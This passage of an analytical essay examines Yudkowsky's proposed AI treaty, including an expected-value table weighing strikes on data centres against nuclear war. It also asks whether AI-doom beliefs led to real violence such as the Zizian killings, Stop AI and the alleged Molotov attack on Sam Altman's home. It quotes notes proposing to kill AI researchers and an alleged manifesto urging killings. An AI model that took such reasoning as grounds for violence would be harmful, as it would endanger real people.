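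Torres does not explain in the Truthdig essay how governments should enforce a ban on AGI. Torres could answer that many international bans rely on inspections, export controls and sanctions, and that a ban with a few violators is still worth having. That would be reasonable for someone whose main complaints about AI are exploited workers, energy use and concentrated power, since one illegal cluster would add little to those harms. But in a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres also wrote that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Someone who believes that needs to say what governments should do when sanctions fail.

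### How much danger would justify a strike?

People who agree that a ban needs some force behind it can still disagree about how much risk to accept in using it. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is 800 million of the eight billion people now alive. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from uncontrolled AI within a hundred years at roughly one in ten, although his figure includes disasters short of extinction.

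To compare this with the danger of retaliation, suppose that a nuclear war would kill four billion people. The last two columns of the table give the highest risk of war at which a strike would still save lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Acceptable risk of war if the strike removes the whole danger | Acceptable risk of war if it removes a tenth of the danger |
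|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 80 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 800 million | 20% | 2% |
| 95% | 7.6 billion | Any | 19% |

If the risk of AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, a strike with a 1 per cent risk of starting a war would do more good than harm in expectation, even if it reduced the AI risk by only a tenth. This result doesn't depend on valuing the far future.

But counting future people greatly changes how much risk seems acceptable. If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a war certain to kill four billion people would be worth starting if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 2.5 million, provided that humanity recovered. If only living people count, the same war would have to lower that chance by fifty percentage points. The case for Yudkowsky's treaty does not depend on longtermism, but a longtermist who relied on expected value alone would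 have much less reason to be careful in enforcing it.

Most of the disagreement about the treaty is about the first column. Yudkowsky belongs in the bottom row, and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would need to be almost sure that a strike would not lead to war. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published that year with his colleague Nate Soares, and judged its case unproven. No one can check estimates of the risk against a record of past extinctions. It is also easy to use the wrong probability. The decision to bomb a data centre should depend on the chance that this particular cluster would kill everyone, which must be lower than the chance that any AI does so this century.

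It is also unclear whether strikes would work. Bombs can destroy a building and its chips, but not what the engineers know, and a government might rebuild underground. Yudkowsky wants the cap on computing power to fall over time because better training methods will let smaller clusters do the same work. As the cap fell, the allies would have to watch, and if necessary threaten, more places. Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, as X-Risk Daily reported in *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). Neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are little guide to how a nuclear power would respond.

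Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the proposal in their book. In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review in The Spectator, the critic objects that the proposal "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war", and mocks the idea that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Yudkowsky's plan assumes that China would belong to the alliance and be as frightened as the United States. If so, the objection would be much weaker, but two rivals that trusted each other that much would already have solved most of the problem. Yudkowsky never expected governments to adopt the plan, and wrote in 2023 that he expected everyone to die. In a later exchange under the LessWrong copy of the article, he said "There is just nothing else left", though he was still no great optimist about policy.

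### Lawful force and private violence

A private person can make the same calculations as a government, so it matters a great deal who may act on them. Yudkowsky (2026) addressed this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that in a well-run state, official force comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn, so they can avoid it, for example by paying their taxes. Private violence, he says, is frightening because nobody can know where it will come from or how to avoid it. He would therefore put the chips that train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and tell every country in advance what would happen if it broke the rules.

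Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a secret data centre, he says, the United States and China should tell it to shut the data centre down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would then use its nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them".

This distinction is real, and it answers critics who treat a call for a treaty as a call for terrorism. But it fits a strike on a country outside the treaty less well than it fits tax law. The North Korean government could avoid the strike by obeying, but people in Seoul or Tokyo could do nothing to avoid the retaliation. It is also questionable to call bombing a country that never signed the agreement "lawful", and predictability does not make an attack legal. Yudkowsky acknowledges that predictable laws can be terribly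 unjust, and that lawful force is not always right and unlawful force is not always wrong.

Some readers on LessWrong rejected the distinction. One commenter under Yudkowsky's copy of the article objected that a person shot by police is no less dead if the shooting was legal. But the commenter accepted that anyone who wants such a treaty to work must support violent enforcement if diplomacy fails, and respected Yudkowsky for admitting it. A reader of the 2026 essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. This reader argued that many states use violence capriciously, and that Parliament's use of force in the English Civil War was legitimate because it upheld rules the king was breaking.

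Yudkowsky argues against private violence mainly because "It would not work." A ban has to cover the whole world, he argues, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere. If the head of one laboratory quit, his employers would replace him, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, he writes, since "We end up 100% dead after slightly more time." He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, and that attacks turn the public and politicians against the cause.

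These are good reasons, and Yudkowsky chose them deliberately, because he thinks they will persuade people who aren't moved by moral appeals. He also objects that unlawful violence frightens people and damages society. But the argument that violence would be futile will only restrain people who believe it.

In 2023 Yudkowsky considered a case in which violence might not have been futile. Someone asked whether he would have supported bombing the laboratory in Wuhan that was studying pathogens in 2019. According to Truthdig, he replied that there was a roughly 50 per cent chance that the laboratory had killed a few million people. If he could bomb it secretly, he said, "I probably do and then throw up a lot"; if people would see, it was "not worth the credibility hit on AGI". Torres presents this as an honest admission that he would probably bomb laboratories in Wuhan. Their paraphrase omits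 that Yudkowsky was imagining a return to 2019 with hindsight, and that he joked he had better uses for a time machine. But the bombing he imagined involves no treaty, warning or government, and his stated reason for not doing it openly is the damage to his credibility on AGI. The argument that violence is futile would do little to deter someone who felt equally sure today that a particular attack would save millions of lives.

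## Have events borne out the warning about violence?

In a 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres expressed fear of true believers and worried that Yudkowsky's words might also influence "our political leaders, or perhaps some lone wolves". No government is known to have attacked a data centre to prevent AGI, and Iran's drone strikes in March 2026 were part of a war over other issues. The evidence since 2023 therefore concerns individuals and small groups.

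Torres's prediction is hard to test because Torres wrote that believers "could" turn violent, which no number of peaceful years would refute. Yet Torres also wrote in the same essay that "It didn't take long for my predictions to prove accurate." At that point Torres had reported proposals, threats and what may have been jokes, but no attack. A fairer test is to ask of each incident what the person believed, whether that belief was the motive, and whether it came from the movements Torres criticises. The specific belief matters because someone who killed to protect trillions of future people would be acting on longtermism, while someone who killed to save their own family from AI would not.

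### The workshop notes and the threats

Torres's most alarming evidence from 2023 is the minutes of an invitation-only workshop on AI safety, held in Berkeley in late 2022. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund initially paid for it. Under a heading about producing safe AI before unsafe AI kills everyone, one entry reads "Solution: be Ted Kaczynski", after the American who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. A later entry is a proposal to do the same to DeepMind and OpenAI, ending with "lol". Another reads "Strategy: We kill all AI researchers."

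Torres admits it is "not clear how serious the participants were". People listing every strategy they can think of will include bad ones, and "lol" suggests at least one of these was a joke. Nobody is known to have acted on any of the strategies.

The participants objected that such acts could be "harmful for AI governance", and that without AGI humanity would "lose a lot of potential value of good things". Neither objection is that murder is wrong, but people rarely write down something so obvious. The second objection is longtermist, and it counts against the killing, because someone who expects a well-designed AGI to bring about a paradise has a reason to keep alive the people who might build it.

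The workshop's links to Yudkowsky are slight. His institute was not directly involved, though it later employed one of the organisers, and he reportedly came to a party after the workshop.

The man who leaked the minutes told Torres he did so because of the threats Torres had been receiving. In October 2022 an anonymous account warned Torres to be careful "or an EA superhero will break your kneecaps", and a different account repeated the message the next day. Someone else threatened to publish Torres's private details. Another correspondent compared Torres's situation to a short film in which a mother kills herself and her disabled daughter, and hoped something "far less extreme" would change Torres's mind.

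Brennan condemns these threats, but says that harassment is common online, particularly against women and nonbinary people, and that people send death threats over films they dislike. If even one person in ten thousand thinks threats are acceptable, Brennan argues, every critic of a large movement will receive some, and it is unfair to blame the other 9,999. Brennan adds that no thinker in these movements supports harassment.

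This is a good defence of the movement's members, but it is less reassuring about lone wolves, since the person to worry about is the one in ten thousand who might turn violent. We can't learn much about that person from the threats either. The senders were anonymous, so nobody can say whether they were effective altruists or people who enjoy frightening strangers, and they wanted to silence a critic rather than stop AGI.

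In 2019 Simon Knutsson, another critic of longtermism, said he was most worried about someone who cares intensely about creating vast amounts of future value "and who believes I stand in the way of that". He had noticed "an unusual tendency to think that killing and violence can be morally right" in effective altruist and existential-risk circles. Unlike most of the later evidence, his account is about longtermism, and it comes from someone who knew these people. But it is still one man's impression, and Truthdig reports no attack on him.

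Torres also cites about ten effective altruists who published a critique of their movement in January 2023, anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding. This is a serious complaint about how the movement treats dissent, but not evidence that anyone was in physical danger.

### The Zizians

The deadliest case involves people who came out of the rationalist community. Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, fell out with its institutions, and in November 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a rationalist gathering in northern California. Journalists call her circle the Zizians. Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

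ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) lists six deaths linked to the group since 2022. One member died during an attack on a California landlord, who was himself later killed. Michelle Zajko, another member, lost her parents, Richard and Rita, when they were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. A US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and another Zizian died in a shoot-out in Vermont in January 2025. California prosecutors have brought separate cases involving the landlord. The table gives the latest reported status of the other cases.

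| Case | Accused | Charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maland's death, Vermont | Teresa Youngblut | Murder | Has pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
| The Zajkos' deaths, Pennsylvania | Michelle Zajko | Murder, burglary and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; denies involvement |
| Arrests in Maryland, February 2025 (state case) | LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing, illegal possession of guns and drugs | Still facing charges in June 2026 |
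| Maryland (federal case) | LaSota | Illegal gun possession by a fugitive | Will represent herself, as of November 2026 |

The federal case entry comes from Fenton (2026), *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. Prosecutors have also charged Zajko with providing the gun that killed Maland. The evidence about her parents' deaths may be thin, as the district attorney said there was still no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*). Zajko has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

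The group's tie to the rationalists is stronger than in any other case, but the motive Torres predicted is missing. The dead outside the group are a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent, none of whom was building AGI. The Pennsylvania prosecutor described an estrangement and said Rita Zajko had texted her daughter an apology a few hours before the shooting. ABC News reports that members appear to share radical beliefs about artificial intelligence, but also about veganism, animal rights and gender identity. No one is charged with killing to prevent human extinction or protect future generations.

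The Zizian case could still support a broader worry. Brennan writes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some conclusions of moral philosophy outside the classroom, "and there, of course, comes the danger". If the trials show that members killed because their reasoning led them to, the Zizians will be an example of people who followed their arguments much further than others do. The group's philosophy may have mattered much less if the trials instead show a family quarrel and a dispute with a landlord.

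### From Stop AI to Altman's house

In late 2025 an AI activist allegedly came close to the kind of violence Torres had in mind. Stop AI, a group in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on developing artificial intelligence and describes its methods as nonviolent civil resistance. In November the group said its co-founder Sam Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's money. According to City Journal, the group also said his violent statements had made others fear he would use the weapon on employees of companies pursuing superintelligence. He then disappeared. Police later answered a call about a man making threats near an OpenAI office, but it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner.

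Kirchner had publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times. Friends recalled that he often talked about AI killing his sister, a fear about someone alive now that has nothing to do with colonising space. By the group's account, other activists also tried to prevent violence, with one member refusing him the money and the group making its fears public.

According to UnHerd (2026), Kirchner met another Stop AI founder through PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The two apparently bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow.

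The attack on Sam Altman's home fits the warning best. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) sets out the federal allegations in an FBI agent's affidavit. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to a driveway gate at one of two neighbouring houses Altman owns. Nobody reported an injury. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

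Police say he was carrying a three-part document under his own name. According to the affidavit, he wrote in the first part that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that he "must lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. The second part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Prosecutors say he used the document to encourage others to continue his "work" (SFist, 2026).

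If the document is his, fear of extinction was at least part of his motive. The affidavit's description of the document does not mention future generations, posthumans or expected value. In a letter to Altman at the end of the document, the writer says he would take Altman's survival as "a sign from the divine", which sounds much more like religious language than like the arithmetic in Bostrom's papers.

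The defence has a different explanation. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and his public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", Newsday (2026) reported. She also said he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger from AI. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm (a legal category that includes incendiary devices) and destroying property with explosives.

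The latest reported hearing was on 8 July. Ward told reporters that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion (treatment in place of ordinary prosecution), but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

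Psychosis and fear of AI could both have contributed. Delusions draw on what a person has seen and heard, and in 2026 a frightened young man had plenty of material about AI killing everyone. But an attack by a psychotic man would be weak evidence for Torres's specific argument that following a philosophy to its conclusion can lead sane, sincere people to violence.

Moreno-Gama's ties to the movement are also unclear. The technology investor Garry Tan calls him a PauseAI member and, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, describes the attack as "the predictable endpoint" of an ideology backed by billions of dollars. Tan's investments give him an interest in discrediting people who want to stop AI. Even if Moreno-Gama was a member, that is weak evidence that PauseAI taught him to be violent, because the group forbids its members even civil disobedience.

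### Attacks without a known doom motive

A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre project. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that a note at the scene read "no data centers". People oppose data centres for many reasons, including electricity bills, water use and noise, and nothing in the note suggests a fear of extinction. Torres's theory does not explain this shooting, which was at least as dangerous as the San Francisco attack.

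Two days after the Molotov cocktail attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's property. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, counted this as a second attack on the house. But Fortune (2026) said it was unclear whether the shooting had targeted Altman, and OpenAI said it was unrelated, so it isn't good evidence of a wave of doomer violence.

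Researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center place the April attacks in a longer history of violence against new technologies. They say such violence tends to occur when people think a technology is doing concentrated harm, believe institutions will not help them, and can identify particular people to blame. A councillor who backs a data centre and the chief executive of OpenAI both fit this pattern as targets, whether the attacker fears for a job, a neighbourhood or the survival of humanity.

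The obvious precedent is Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly twenty years because he thought modern technology was a disaster for humanity. His campaign ended before anybody had heard of longtermism or effective altruism, so a belief in technological catastrophe can accompany murder without TESCREAL. His case is also a reason to take that belief seriously as a risk factor, as Tech Policy Press does when it argues that fear of the end times can push people into acts they might not otherwise commit.

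### Does talk of doom lead to violence?

Talk of AI doom plausibly does lead to violence sometimes. Someone who hears that a company will probably kill their family has a stronger reason to attack it than someone who hears that its products are overrated. But Tan's phrase "predictable endpoint" is a much stronger claim, and a rough calculation shows why one attack cannot support it.

Suppose ten million Americans believe that AI will probably kill everyone. At the ordinary American homicide rate of about five per 100,000 people a year, any group that size would account for around 500 killings a year. One alleged attempted murder by a believer is therefore no sign that believers are more violent than other people. His alleged document does suggest that the belief helped him choose his target, but we can't tell from it whether he would have attacked someone else, or nobody, if he had never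 heard of AGI. To learn that, researchers would have to compare many people who hold the belief with similar people who don't, and a handful of cases is far too few.

A young man in Texas could also have learned to fear extinction from the AI companies' own executives. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and Platformer asks how anybody could do that now, when he and his rivals had spent a decade helping to create it. Altman suggested another influence, a critical profile of him that The New Yorker had published the same week.

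Calling all of this TESCREAL does not help to identify the cause. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) still warns of dangerous ideologies, but describes the danger as coming from people trying "to build a Digital God", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man accused of attacking Altman wanted to stop them. Because the label covers both sides, almost any violence over AI will seem to confirm that the TESCREAL bundle is dangerous.

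Softer language might prevent some attacks, but if the danger is real, the public needs to hear about it, and people who think AI may kill everyone cannot be expected to call it a minor concern. Platformer suggests instead giving people a real say over AI, because those who think they can restrain the companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence. It notes that OpenAI has lobbied against several laws that would have provided this. The suggestion fits the West Point researchers' account, in which a loss of faith in institutions is part of what makes people dangerous.

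Yudkowsky responded to the attack with his 2026 essay on law and private violence. Some readers thought he had not engaged with how an attacker would think. One objected to his statement that killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. The reader said this comparison treated the violence as obviously evil and unrelated to the goal, whereas people who want to kill Altman believe that killing him would help.
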